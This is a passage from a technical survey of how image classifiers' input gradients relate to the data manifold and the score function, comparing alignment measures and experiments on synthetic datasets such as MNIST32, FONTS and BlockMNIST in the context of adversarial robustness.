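where $\rho$ is the distance to the decision boundary and $\theta$ is the angle between the loss gradient at $x_0$ and the vector from $x_0$ to $x_1$. This resembles the formula for a tilted boundary, with the direction to the other class in place of the manifold.

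These two directions can be at right angles. One dataset in the paper has its classes on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The most robust classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, and its gradients point straight inwards or outwards, so their cosine with $\Delta x$ is 1. But if we take each sphere as the data manifold, these gradients are perpendicular to it, so the classifier fails the tangent test with a tangent fraction of 0, while a random vector gets 0.999.

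Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues define the measure for only two classes and leave the extension to more for future work. For real images they have to estimate $\Delta x$ with a generative model, and errors in the estimate limit the cosine that even an ideal gradient can reach. If an image lies where the classes overlap, the nearest point of the other class is the image itself, so $\Delta x$ is zero and the cosine is undefined. They suspect something close to this happens in their chest X-rays, where the disease varies continuously in severity and most patients are near the diagnostic threshold.

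*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) measures how much a classifier's gradient changes during a diffusion model's denoising process, without comparing the gradient to a reference direction. It treats a stable gradient as an informative one. On photographs of faces, the robust classifier's gradient changed much less than the non-robust classifier's. Stability is useful for guiding a generator, but it doesn't show whether the gradient points in a meaningful direction. For example, a linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, even if its weights are meaningless.

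### Input alignment and its relatives

Input alignment is at most the image's length, so a bright image can have a higher value than a dark one even when both make the same angle with their gradients. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues divide by $\|x\|$, which turns the measure into an absolute cosine between 0 and 1. The absolute value removes the sign, so a gradient that points in the exact opposite direction to the image still scores 1.

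As with the two-pixel classifiers, the measure also depends on how one stores the image. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel of $(0,1,0)$ lowers the input alignment from 0.8 to 0.1. Changing the pixel range from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies the alignment by 255 but does not change the angle. Dividing each colour channel by its standard deviation, a routine step before training, changes both the alignment and the angle.

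Where a pixel is exactly zero, as in the black background of a handwritten digit, the gradient at that pixel adds nothing to the inner product and affects the alignment only by making the gradient longer. Etmann and colleagues note that a gradient can therefore correctly mark the absence of a stroke as important without increasing the alignment. In the three-pixel example, the gradient's entry of 3 at the dark first pixel has this effect, and the alignment would be 1 without it.

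Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues object that an interpretable gradient need not highlight the whole image in proportion to its brightness. In their experiments on the digits 3 and 5, an adversarially trained network's gradient had an average cosine of 0.345 with the estimated $\Delta x$, but an average absolute cosine of only 0.040 with the image. The objection is sound, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret because they scaled the pixels from −1 to 1. Most pixels are black background, which is −1 on that scale, so the image vector consists largely of background. With black at 0, the gap might have been smaller.

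Walker and colleagues measure something similar with all the classes at once. They stack the logit gradients into a matrix, the Jacobian, and find its top right singular vector, the input direction that moves the logits most. Their normal alignment is the absolute cosine between this vector and the image, averaged over the data. Their effective rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, and it equals 1 if all the logit gradients lie on a single line. Both numbers are necessary because the top direction can match the image while most of what separates the classes is in the other directions.

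Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, consider images and gradients too different to compare value by value, so they compare edges. They reduce the gradient to its signs, convert it and the image to greyscale, and usually smooth both. They then keep only the strongest edges of each, and measure how far the two edge maps $A$ and $B$ coincide, for instance by

$$\mathrm{Dice}(A,B)=\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

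The value runs from 0 to 1. If two unrelated maps each mark a share $q$ of the pixels, the expected value is about $q$, so chance level is roughly 0.05 when keeping the top 5 per cent of edges and 0.4 when keeping the top 40 per cent.

Wang and colleagues intend the measure as a quick estimate of robustness. Across 38 classifiers and vision-language models, it ranked pairs of models in the same order as real attacks did 84 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Shuffling the positions of the gradient's entries reduced this to 62 per cent, so most of the information is in the position of the edges and some is in simpler statistics of the gradient. Agreement also depends a good deal on which of the procedure's 4,608 possible settings is used, and rose to 98 per cent when the settings were chosen with the correct order already known. The measure also ignores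 the class, so a map that only traced the outlines in the photograph would score highly. Guided backpropagation produces such maps even from networks with random weights.

### LPIPS similarity

The measures so far work on pixel values, and a shift of one pixel to the left can ruin a cosine without troubling a human viewer. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed a distance that comes closer to human judgement, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the activations inside. *GreedyPixel* (2025) gives the formula as

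$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(a,b)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}w_l\,\big\|\hat\phi_l(a)_{h,w}-\hat\phi_l(b)_{h,w}\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat\phi_l$ is the normalised activation map of layer $l$, with height $H_l$ and width $W_l$, and the weights $w_l$ come from fitting the distance to human judgements. Identical images have distance 0. Srinivas and colleagues compare gradients with scores this way and plot one minus the distance, so that higher means more similar.

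Zhang and colleagues tested LPIPS against human judgements of distorted images. The images came from artificial distortions and from programs that sharpen, colour or enlarge pictures, and people chose which of two versions was closer to the original. People often disagree, and even when 80 per cent choose one version, two people picked at random agree only 68 per cent of the time. It is an open question whether weights fitted to these judgements suit gradients, which are a different kind of object from distorted photographs. *Self-Guided Diffusion Model for Accelerating Computational Fluid Dynamics* (2025) defends LPIPS for pictures of fluid flow because deep networks detect textures and patterns at many scales in any domain. The argument may hold for robust gradients, which have such patterns. It is less convincing for the gradients of ordinary networks, which look like static, and a sweep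 from ordinary to robust models includes both.

LPIPS also depends on the network used to compute it, which *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) calls its main limitation. Srinivas and colleagues and *Synthetic Leprosy Image Generation Using Mask-Conditioned Latent Diffusion and Transfer Learning* (2026) use AlexNet, an early image classifier, while *CD-RCM* (2026) uses another network, VGG, for microscope images. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* adds that LPIPS measures perceptual similarity, not usefulness for a task. So a gradient can resemble the score without highlighting the features that distinguish a cat from a dog.

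Before any of this, someone has to turn the gradient into an image. The network expects pixel values in a fixed range, but a gradient's entries can have any size and either sign. Three reasonable conversions give different pictures of the vectors in the three-pixel example:

| Conversion | Gradient $(3,4,0)$ | Score $(-1,0,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest entry black (0), highest white (1) | $(0.75,\,1,\,0)$ | $(0,\,1,\,1)$ |
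| Zero is mid-grey (0.5) | $(0.875,\,1,\,0.5)$ | $(0,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ |
| Absolute values, largest white | $(0.75,\,1,\,0)$ | $(1,\,0,\,0)$ |

The third entry is zero in both vectors, yet the top row makes it black in one picture and white in the other. The bottom row hides the fact that the two vectors have opposite signs at the first entry. The middle row avoids both problems, but without clipping, a single extreme entry can turn all the others grey.

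LPIPS has no theoretical chance level, because its value depends on the network and the conversion as well as on the images. An experimenter could measure one by comparing each gradient with the score at an unrelated image. Srinivas and colleagues report no such baseline, so their curves can show that the similarity rises and falls with robustness but not how far above chance it is.

### Which gradient the measure uses

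Each formula takes a vector $g$, but papers use different vectors for it. Bordt and colleagues use the logit gradient of the predicted class, and Etmann and colleagues mostly do the same. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use the gradient of the loss. The loss is the negative log-probability of the label, so its gradient points in the opposite direction to the gradient of the log-probability. This flips the sign of a cosine but doesn't change the tangent fraction or the input alignment. The choice of label also matters for misclassified images, because the true and predicted labels give different gradients. Wang and colleagues use the true label when they have it and the predicted label otherwise.

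The logit gradient has a deeper problem, which came up earlier. Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit $f_i$ adds $\nabla h$ to every logit gradient but changes no prediction, because the factor $e^h$ cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{f_i+h}}{\sum_j e^{f_j+h}}=\frac{e^h\,e^{f_i}}{e^h\sum_j e^{f_j}}=\frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}},$$

whatever the input.

Suppose a logit has gradient $(3,4,0)$. Adding $h(x)=-6x_1$ to every logit changes this gradient to $(-3,4,0)$, and its cosine with the score goes from −0.6 to 0.6. Adding $h(x)=-4x_2$ instead changes it to $(3,0,0)$, which has a tangent fraction of 1 and an input alignment of 0. All three classifiers make the same predictions, on and off the manifold, and are equally robust. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless. Normal alignment has the same weakness, because the shift adds $\nabla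 h$ to every row of the Jacobian. A large enough $\nabla h$ in the direction of the image brings normal alignment close to 1.

Summing the logit gradients of all $C$ classes makes the problem worse, because adding $h$ to every logit shifts the sum by $C\,\nabla h$. The predictions do not depend on the summed gradient at all. If $h$ is minus the average of the logits, the new logits add up to zero at every input, so their summed gradient is zero everywhere, but the predictions are unchanged.

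Srinivas and colleagues use this sum in their main comparison on CIFAR-10, where the score comes from a diffusion model of all the images regardless of class. They reason that summing over classes gives the gradient of the overall density. Under the density that Srinivas and Fleuret read into the logits, however, the overall log-density is $\log\sum_i e^{f_i}$ plus a constant, and its gradient is

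$$\sum_i p_i\,\nabla f_i,$$

which weights each class by its probability $p_i$. For a confident classifier this is almost the predicted class's logit gradient alone, while the plain sum gives the other nine classes equal weight. Srinivas and colleagues repeated the comparison with the predicted class's gradient and a diffusion model that takes the class into account, and found no qualitative difference. That makes it less likely that the plain sum caused the result. It doesn't remove the shift, which affects a single logit gradient too.

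How much this matters in practice is unclear. Nobody chooses $h$ when training a network, and the $h$ in a trained network may well be harmless. But the cross-entropy loss does not constrain $h$, even in adversarial training, so $h$ depends on the architecture, the starting weights and any penalty on the weights or logits. A correlation between robustness and the direction of logit gradients could therefore come partly from $h$, which has no effect on robustness.

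The remedy is to use quantities in which $h$ cancels. One is the difference between two logits, which Etmann and colleagues use for a "binarized" version of input alignment. Another is the log-probability, whose gradient is a weighted sum of such differences:

$$\nabla\log p_i=\sum_{j\neq i}p_j\,(\nabla f_i-\nabla f_j).$$

This is also the gradient that the theory of the Bayes classifier describes. If the classifier is nearly certain, all the weights $p_j$ are tiny and rounding errors can distort the direction, so the logit differences are safer.

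Tests that delete pixels and record the change in a logit are also affected by $h$. Srinivas and Fleuret show that this change measures how much less likely the altered image is under the classifier's implicit density. They recommend recording the change in the probabilities or in accuracy instead.

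## Experiments on datasets whose manifold is known exactly

Measuring a tangent fraction requires the tangent space at each image, which is unknown for photographs. Some researchers therefore generate their images with a program that has a few adjustable inputs. The manifold is then the set of images the program can draw, and the tangent space at each image can be computed by differentiating the image with respect to those inputs. Any misalignment between the classifier's gradient and the tangent space is then due to the classifier and not to a poor estimate of the manifold.

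### Digits from a decoder

Bordt and colleagues built such a dataset from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their program is one half of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, in this case 10 numbers, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and also pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution, called the prior, so that random codes from the prior decode into plausible digits. The procedure has four steps:

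1. Train the autoencoder on MNIST.
2. Pass the MNIST images through it, and train an auxiliary classifier to recover their labels from the codes and the reconstructed images.
3. Draw a new code $z$ from the prior, decode it into an image $G(z)$, and label the image with the auxiliary classifier.
4. Compute the decoder's Jacobian $J$ at $z$, which holds the derivative of every pixel with respect to every entry of the code. Its 10 columns span the tangent space.

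The fourth step works because a small change to one entry of the code moves the image along the corresponding column of $J$ and gives another image that the decoder can produce. If the columns are linearly independent, the projection onto the tangent space is $P = J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top$.

The auxiliary classifier matched 96 per cent of the MNIST test labels. Its errors do little harm because its output defines the correct label in the new dataset. To improve the images, Bordt and colleagues kept each one with a probability equal to the square of the auxiliary classifier's confidence, so a digit labelled with 50 per cent confidence had a one in four chance of being kept. This removes many of the ambiguous digits between classes but doesn't move the manifold. However, autoencoders of this kind often leave some entries of the code almost unused. Changing such an entry barely changes the image,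 yet its column counts as a full tangent direction, so the effective dimension may be lower than 10.

The resulting dataset, MNIST32, consists of 32 by 32 pixel images that lie on a 10-dimensional manifold in 1,024-dimensional space. Bordt and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on it to over 99 per cent accuracy. They also trained the same architecture against Euclidean attacks with a radius chosen at random from 1, 4 and 8. An attack with the largest radius can turn 64 pixels from black to white. They report the mean tangent fractions, and the other rows of the table are calculated from them.

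| | Random vector | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tangent fraction | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Squared length in the tangent space | 1% | 10% | 46% |
| Squared length off the manifold | 99% | 90% | 54% |
| Angle to the tangent space | 84° | 72° | 47° |
| Squared length per tangent direction, relative to a normal direction | 1 | 11 | 87 |

On this dataset, robust training turns gradients strongly towards the manifold but does not make them lie along it. The manifold's 10 tangent directions, out of 1,024 in total, hold 46 per cent of the robust network's squared gradient, against 1 per cent by chance. More than half is therefore still off the manifold. The 46 per cent comes from squaring the mean tangent fraction, which slightly understates the mean of the squares, but the off-manifold share would drop below half only if the tangent fractions had a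 standard deviation above 0.19.

The same numbers can be read as sensitivities. About 99 per cent of the energy in small random noise is normal to the manifold. This normal part produces 90 per cent of the noise's effect on the output in the standard network, but only 54 per cent in the robust network.

Bordt and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline, from autoencoder to classifier, 10 times with ordinary training. In nine of the runs, the different gradient-based explanation methods ranked in the same order by alignment. The comparison between standard and robust networks uses only one pair of training settings, and it uses logit gradients, which the predictions do not fully determine. These two limitations are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.31 versus 0.68, but they may well affect its exact size.

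### Larger images and longer training

To test the effect of image size, Bordt and colleagues added a final layer to the decoder that enlarges each digit to 256 by 256 pixels by averaging neighbouring values. The layer is differentiable, so they could still compute the tangent spaces. The tangent fractions fell for the gradient and for every explanation method. Bordt and colleagues conjecture that alignment is harder when the manifold has fewer dimensions relative to the pixel space. However, they also replaced the small network with the much deeper ResNet-18, which may have contributed to the drop.

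They also tracked the tangent fraction on MNIST32 during training. It starts at chance, rises quickly in the first steps, and then declines as the network fits the labels more closely. Adversarial training avoids the decline, so part of the difference between the finished networks comes from the standard network losing alignment it had gained earlier in training.

In another run, they assigned the labels at random and trained the network for 3,000 epochs so that it could memorise them. The gradients still reflected some of the manifold's structure. The Bayes classifier can't explain this, because random labels make every class equally likely at every image, so the Bayes classifier's output is constant and its gradient is zero. Some of the alignment must therefore come from the way networks learn, regardless of the labels.

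### Theory for flat manifolds

A simple model shows how this can happen. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study the network

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\max(w_i\cdot x,\,0),$$

where training changes only the vectors $w_i$. The data lie in a flat $k$-dimensional subspace through the origin. Each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of training inputs to $w_i$, and all of these lie in the subspace. The normal part of $w_i$ therefore never moves from its random starting value.

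The input gradient at $x$ is the sum of $u_iw_i$ over the active units, meaning those with $w_i\cdot x>0$. Its normal part is a sum of leftover random numbers. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with standard starting weights, the length of this part is very probably at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{a}{2}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)},$$

where $a$ is the share of units that are active, and at most twice that. If half the units are active and the dimensions are those of MNIST32, it is between 0.5 and 1, however long training lasts.

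In this model the tangent fraction starts at chance and rises as the network learns, because only the tangent part of the weights changes. The labels affect the size and sign of the updates but can't take them out of the subspace, which would explain the run with random labels. The model may also explain the effect of image size. Going from 32 to 256 pixels a side makes the distances between images about eight times longer, so a tangent gradient one eighth as long can separate the classes equally well. The leftover normal part stays about the same length. The model doesn't explain why alignment later declines. MNIST32 is also curved, so a sum of its images may not be tangent at a given image.

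If leftover weights are the problem, some fixes take less computation than adversarial training. Melamed and colleagues prove that smaller starting weights shrink the normal part in proportion, and that weight decay shrinks it a little at every step. They tested smaller starting weights on MNIST digits reduced to a 32-dimensional subspace. Attacks at right angles to the subspace then needed larger perturbations, while attacks within it were almost unaffected. A network can therefore become more robust off the manifold without adversarial training or learning anything more about digits.

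Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, reply that the leftover weights matter only because training stops early. Lyu and Li proved that, under certain conditions, the weights of such a network grow without limit while their direction approaches that of a maximum-margin solution. In that solution every $w_i$ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so if the data lie on a flat subspace, $w_i$ has no component normal to that subspace. Haldar and colleagues accept that Melamed and colleagues' result still applies to networks trained in practice, which never reach the limit, but they deny that the leftover weights are the main cause of off-manifold vulnerability.

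Haldar and colleagues model data as several clusters, each on its own flat piece that is shifted by a random vector with components in all directions, including those normal to the piece. Since the shift is the same for every image in a cluster, it helps to predict the label. The network's weights come to depend on it, and so they keep a normal component even at convergence. Haldar and colleagues prove that as the number of pixels grows and the manifold's dimension stays fixed, the change per pixel needed to fool the network tends to zero. The Euclidean length of the perturbation levels off near that of an attack along the manifold, so the vulnerability is much less severe by that measure.

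In simulations with 100 intrinsic dimensions, the on-manifold share of an unrestricted attack fell as they added dimensions to the surrounding space. Smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly, which favours their explanation over one based on weights left over from initialization. They also put grey borders around MNIST images, which adds pixels without changing any distance between images. Smaller perturbations were then enough to fool the classifier, down to a limit. Adding borders is a cleaner manipulation than enlarging the digits, but it supports Bordt and colleagues' conjecture only indirectly, because the experiment measured vulnerability and not the direction of gradients.

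Melamed and colleagues attribute the normal part of the gradient to noise from the starting weights, while Haldar and colleagues attribute it to real differences between the clusters, as with two classes that lie on parallel lines. Removing the normal part should not reduce accuracy if it is noise, but it might if it reflects a real difference. A low tangent fraction is not enough to tell which kind of normal part a network has.

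### A perfect classifier with gradients at right angles

If the data lie on a flat subspace, convergence to the maximum-margin solution makes the classifier's gradient tangent to it. Bordt and colleagues prove that this does not hold in general for curved manifolds. For any number of dimensions $d>1$, they construct a manifold and a maximum-margin classifier with zero test error whose gradient is tangent to the manifold at more than 49 per cent of the data and orthogonal to it at more than 49 per cent.

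The manifold is a closed curve along the edges of a hypercube. It alternates between the first coordinate and one of the others. In three dimensions it begins

$$(-\tfrac12,0,0)\to(\tfrac12,0,0)\to(\tfrac12,1,0)\to(-\tfrac12,1,0)\to(-\tfrac12,1,1),$$

and some connecting pieces then bring it back to the start. Half of the curve's length runs along the first coordinate and half runs at right angles to it. The label is the sign of $x_1$, and a thin band around $x_1=0$ contains no data.

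The maximum-margin classifier puts its boundary at $x_1=0$, and its gradient at every data point is a positive multiple of $(1,0,\dots,0)$. This gradient is tangent to the curve where the curve runs along the first coordinate and orthogonal to it everywhere else. Rounding off the corners to make the curve smooth uses up a little of its length, which is why the figure is 49 per cent instead of 50. The proof uses an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, and Bordt and colleagues also simulated the problem by training a finite network.

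They conclude that generalisation alone does not align gradients with the manifold, and that something else, such as adversarial training, is needed. But the example also seems to be evidence that robustness is not sufficient. The boundary already lies midway between the classes wherever the curve crosses from one to the other, so adversarial training has no tilt to remove. The label is constant along the edge from $(\tfrac12,0,0)$ to $(\tfrac12,1,0)$, so a gradient tangent to that edge would point in a direction irrelevant to the label. The orthogonal gradient is sensible because it points away from the other class.

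How often this happens with photographs depends on whether small realistic changes to an image bring it closer to another class. With 10 or more tangent directions at each image, some probably do. The theorem's one-dimensional curve is an extreme case, but it shows that a tangent fraction below 1 isn't always a defect.

### Where attacks go

An attack that follows the gradient will leave the manifold if the gradient is mostly normal to it, so the perturbed images provide another way to study the gradient's direction. In the smallest such experiment, Kim and colleagues used two clouds of points and found that adversarial training reduced the tilt of the decision boundary. Each cloud contained 3,000 points from an elongated Gaussian distribution. The ordinary network, with 128 hidden units, classified all the test points correctly despite its tilted boundary. The two robust networks were trained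 against attacks of radius 0.25 and 0.5.

The result comes from pictures of three networks, with no measurement of the angle. Its advantage is that one can write down the Bayes classifier. For two Gaussian classes with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, the gradient of the Bayes classifier is a multiple of

$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2).$$

The inverse covariance magnifies any difference between the means in the direction where the data vary least. Suppose the clouds have standard deviations of 0.3 along their length and 0.01 across it, and the means differ by 1 along and 0.01 across. The formula gives $(11,100)$, so the ideal gradient points mainly across the clouds. Here the tilt improves classification, and a robust network that removes it moves away from the Bayes classifier. If the means differ only lengthwise, the Bayes classifier has no tilt and the two accounts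 agree. Adding a small offset across the clouds would be a simple way to test which account is right.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) used FONTS, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Six numbers control the transformation, and the drawing process is differentiable. Given an adversarial example, they fixed the letter and font and searched for the transformation whose image was closest to the adversarial example.

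The closest image was almost always the original letter, so the distance from the adversarial example to the manifold was nearly the length of the perturbation. Stutz and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold in an almost orthogonal direction.

That conclusion is sound, but it is little evidence about classifiers in particular. The manifold for one letter in one font takes up 6 of 784 dimensions, so a random perturbation would also have 99.6 per cent of its length off the manifold. The distance also changes little when a perturbation has a sizeable tangent component. A perturbation with a tangent fraction of 0.31, the figure for the standard network on MNIST32, would still end up 95 per cent of its length away from a flat manifold. The "almost orthogonal" result on FONTS is therefore compatible with the "three times chance" result on MNIST32.

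Stutz and colleagues also argue theoretically that the loss gradient must be orthogonal to the manifold, because a well-trained classifier has a loss near zero everywhere on the manifold and so the loss hardly changes along it. The argument requires the loss to be exactly constant along the manifold. With two classes, the loss gradient is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by a factor that approaches zero as the classifier becomes more confident. That factor shrinks the tangent and normal parts equally, so a low loss alone does not make the gradient orthogonal.

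Stutz and colleagues' other experiments on FONTS are more informative. They attacked the classifiers along the manifold by changing the transformation instead of the pixels. Such attacks were harder to find, and the resulting images looked like ordinary rotations and distortions of the letter. When they increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, the success rate of these attacks fell along with the test error. The success rate of ordinary pixel attacks barely changed unless they used adversarial training. This agrees with the two-pixel example, in which no number of valid images could distinguish the classifiers.

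### Natural-looking images and the price of exactness

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) made On-Manifold ImageNet, a more realistic dataset than letters or digits, which have little texture. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on photographs from 10 broad ImageNet categories. For each of 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs, they then searched for the generator code whose output looked most similar, and replaced the photograph with that output. Every image therefore lies exactly on the generator's manifold.

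Lin and colleagues trained networks against attacks on the pixels, attacks on the generator's code, or both. The accuracies on test images, in per cent, were:

| Training | No attack | Attack on pixels | Attack along the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Against pixel attacks | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| Against attacks along the manifold | 78.1 | 0.3 | 27.5 |
| Against both | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

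The two columns of attacks have different size limits, so accuracies can be compared only within a column. Training against one kind of attack gave little protection from the other. This fits the idea that pixel-space training mostly suppresses the network's sensitivity to changes off the manifold and leaves it sensitive to changes along it. The experiment measured accuracy, not gradients, but the gradients' tangent fraction could also be measured, because the generator's Jacobian gives the tangent spaces. If the idea is right, the tangent fraction should be high for the network trained on pixel attacks and low for the one trained along the manifold, even though each is robust to the kind of attack it was trained on.

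Knowing the manifold exactly removes the largest source of error in a tangent fraction, which is estimating the tangents. With real images, whose tangents are estimated, a low fraction could be the result of a bad estimate. An exact manifold also lets an experimenter change the number of pixels while keeping the manifold's dimension fixed.

The data are limited to images the generator can produce. Decoders with short codes produce smooth images, so fine detail is off the manifold by construction. In real photographs, some fine detail, such as a dog's fur, is on the manifold. MNIST32 may therefore overstate how much of a noisy gradient would be off the manifold of real photographs.

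Another drawback is that the score is undefined, because data that lie exactly on a thin surface have no density in pixel space and therefore no log-density to differentiate. Adding a little Gaussian noise creates a density. Bordt and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the score of each class then behaves as it did for the noisy two-pixel camera and is tangent at points exactly on the manifold. Gradients that follow the manifold and gradients that follow the score should therefore both be tangent at the points where they measured gradients. Distinguishing the two would require images slightly off the surface. Knowing the tangent space also does not reveal which of its directions matter for the label, which is why some datasets include a planted uninformative part.

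## Experiments on datasets whose informative part is known

A gradient can have a tangent fraction of 1 and still highlight something irrelevant to the label, such as the sofa next to a dog. Testing for this requires images in which one part determines the label and another part carries no information about it.

### Digits next to an uninformative block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset of this kind called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked vertically in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, contains the same square pattern of lines in every image.

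Shah and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a ResNet-18, with one version of each trained in the ordinary way and another trained to resist Euclidean attacks. All the networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy on test images, and blanking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions, so they clearly classify by the digit. Yet the ordinary networks' logit gradients highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit. The share of the largest gradient entries that fell in the null block was also much higher for the ordinary networks. Shah and colleagues got the same result with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

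In a control dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, the digit is always on top. Ordinary networks trained on it had gradients on the digit and hardly any on the null block. So ordinary training does not always produce gradients on uninformative pixels, and the random placement of the digit in BlockMNIST must be responsible for them.

Shah and colleagues call their explanation feature leakage, meaning that the gradient at one image also highlights places where the informative part appears in other images. Half of the BlockMNIST training images have their digit at the bottom, so a stroke there is evidence about the label, and the network remains sensitive to such strokes even when the digit is on top. This is compatible with the blanking test, which removes a familiar pattern rather than drawing part of a digit. Shah and colleagues accept that the sensitivity is natural in hindsight, but object that a user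 would misread the map as showing that the pattern itself matters.

Convolutional networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top got only about 55 per cent right when the digit was at the bottom, where guessing gives 50, so they had learned to rely on the top of the image. If they had treated the top and bottom alike, as one might expect of convolutional networks, the control should have made no difference.

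The control is also evidence against leftover starting weights as the reason gradients mark the null block. Melamed and colleagues attribute the normal part of the gradient to these weights, but leftover weights should mark the null block wherever the digit is. On four standard image datasets, Shah and colleagues also found that gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and uncorrelated with them. However, Melamed and colleagues' model suggests how leakage could arise. Training adds multiples of the images to the weights, so digits at the bottom leave traces in the weights for the bottom half, and these traces can appear in the gradient at any image.

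SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did not remove the leakage. Its maps of the ordinary networks still highlighted the null block at all three noise levels that Shah and colleagues tried. This fits poorly with the view that SmoothGrad and robust training produce clean gradients for the same reason. Averaging can't change a network's gradient much if it is nearly the same throughout the neighbourhood of an image, whereas adversarial training can change the network itself.

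### The theorem and a ten-number version

To prove that leakage occurs, Shah and colleagues simplified BlockMNIST. An input has $d$ blocks, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability:

$$x=[\eta g_1,\;\dots,\;y u^*+\eta g_j,\;\dots,\;\eta g_d].$$

Here $u^*$ is a fixed pattern of length 1, the $g_i$ are random vectors of length at most 1, and $\eta$ is a noise level below $1/(10d)$. The signal's position $j$ is random but always in the first half of the blocks, so the second half contains only noise in every input.

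The theorem states that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of infinite width, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose loss gradient has the same non-zero length on every block in the first half and is zero on every block in the second half. The gradient therefore separates blocks that sometimes carry signal from blocks that never do, but does not show which block carries it in a given input. An earlier result by Chizat and Bach implies that gradient descent, if it converges, reaches a maximum-margin classifier, but the theorem does not guarantee that every such classifier has this kind of gradient.

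Shah and colleagues then simulated the simplest case, with ten blocks of one number each and no noise. Every input has a single non-zero entry, $+1$ or $-1$, in one of the first five positions. An ordinary network with 10,000 hidden units had equal gradients on all five positions. The same architecture, trained against attacks that could change every entry by up to 0.35, had a gradient only on the non-zero entry. Both networks classified every test input correctly.

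The size of the attack explains much of this. The classifier in the theorem effectively labels an input by the sign of $x_1+\dots+x_5$. For the input $(1,0,\dots,0)$ this sum is 1, and lowering each of the five entries by 0.35 turns it into $-0.75$. Any attack larger than 0.2 defeats the rule. A classifier that ignores small entries does better:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\max(x_i-t,0)-\max(-x_i-t,0)\big].$$

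With $t=0.4$, the same attack lowers the first entry to 0.65, which still counts, and the others to $-0.35$, which do not. The gradient of $f$ at the original input is non-zero only in the first position, as in the robust network. Shah and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that adversarial training with a radius near 0.5 leads to this classifier with $t=1/3$. That threshold is too low, because the classifier fails with it once the radius reaches 0.4. A higher threshold fixes this without changing the gradient at the data.

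Without noise, the data are ten isolated points with no tangent directions, so the tangent fraction is zero for both networks, and an account based on tangent spaces cannot explain the difference between them. Input alignment does differ, at 0.45 for the ordinary network and 1, the maximum, for the robust one. Sparsity might also explain the difference. When attacks limit the change to each entry separately, the theorem of Lunk and colleagues favours gradients with a small sum of absolute entries, and one non-zero entry is better than five. This explanation is less convincing for the main BlockMNIST experiments, where the attacks were Euclidean.

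A little Gaussian noise gives the ten points a density, so that one can compute the Bayes classifier. At the input $(1,0,\dots,0)$, the gradient of its log-probability for the correct class is then very nearly proportional to

$$(1,\;\tfrac14,\;\tfrac14,\;\tfrac14,\;\tfrac14,\;0,\;0,\;0,\;0,\;0).$$

The nearest inputs of the other class have their $-1$ in positions two to five and are at a distance of 1.41, while $(-1,0,\dots,0)$ is at 2. So the Bayes classifier leaks too. It has 20 per cent of its squared gradient on the four positions that are empty in this input but carry signal in others. The ordinary network has 80 per cent there, and the robust one has none.

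This is a problem for the claim by Srinivas and colleagues that the Bayes classifier's gradient is zero on distractors. The four positions contain only noise here, so they are distractors under the definition, but the class scores do not cancel on them. The problem probably doesn't arise in BlockMNIST itself, because the nearest image of the other class should have its digit in the same block.

### A fixed letter, and a number for leakage

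Srinivas and colleagues made their own version of BlockMNIST, with the letter "A" in place of the pattern of lines. They trained one ResNet-18 normally and another against Euclidean attacks, then added noise to either the digit or the letter and measured how much the output changed. They call the ratio of the two effects relative noise robustness. By this measure, even the normally trained network was more robust to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in the network trained against attacks.

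If the result holds for very small noise, the argument used for off-manifold noise also implies that the ordinary network's gradient is larger on the digit than on the letter. Leakage would then be partial, and the theorem, in which the two gradients are equal, would overstate it.

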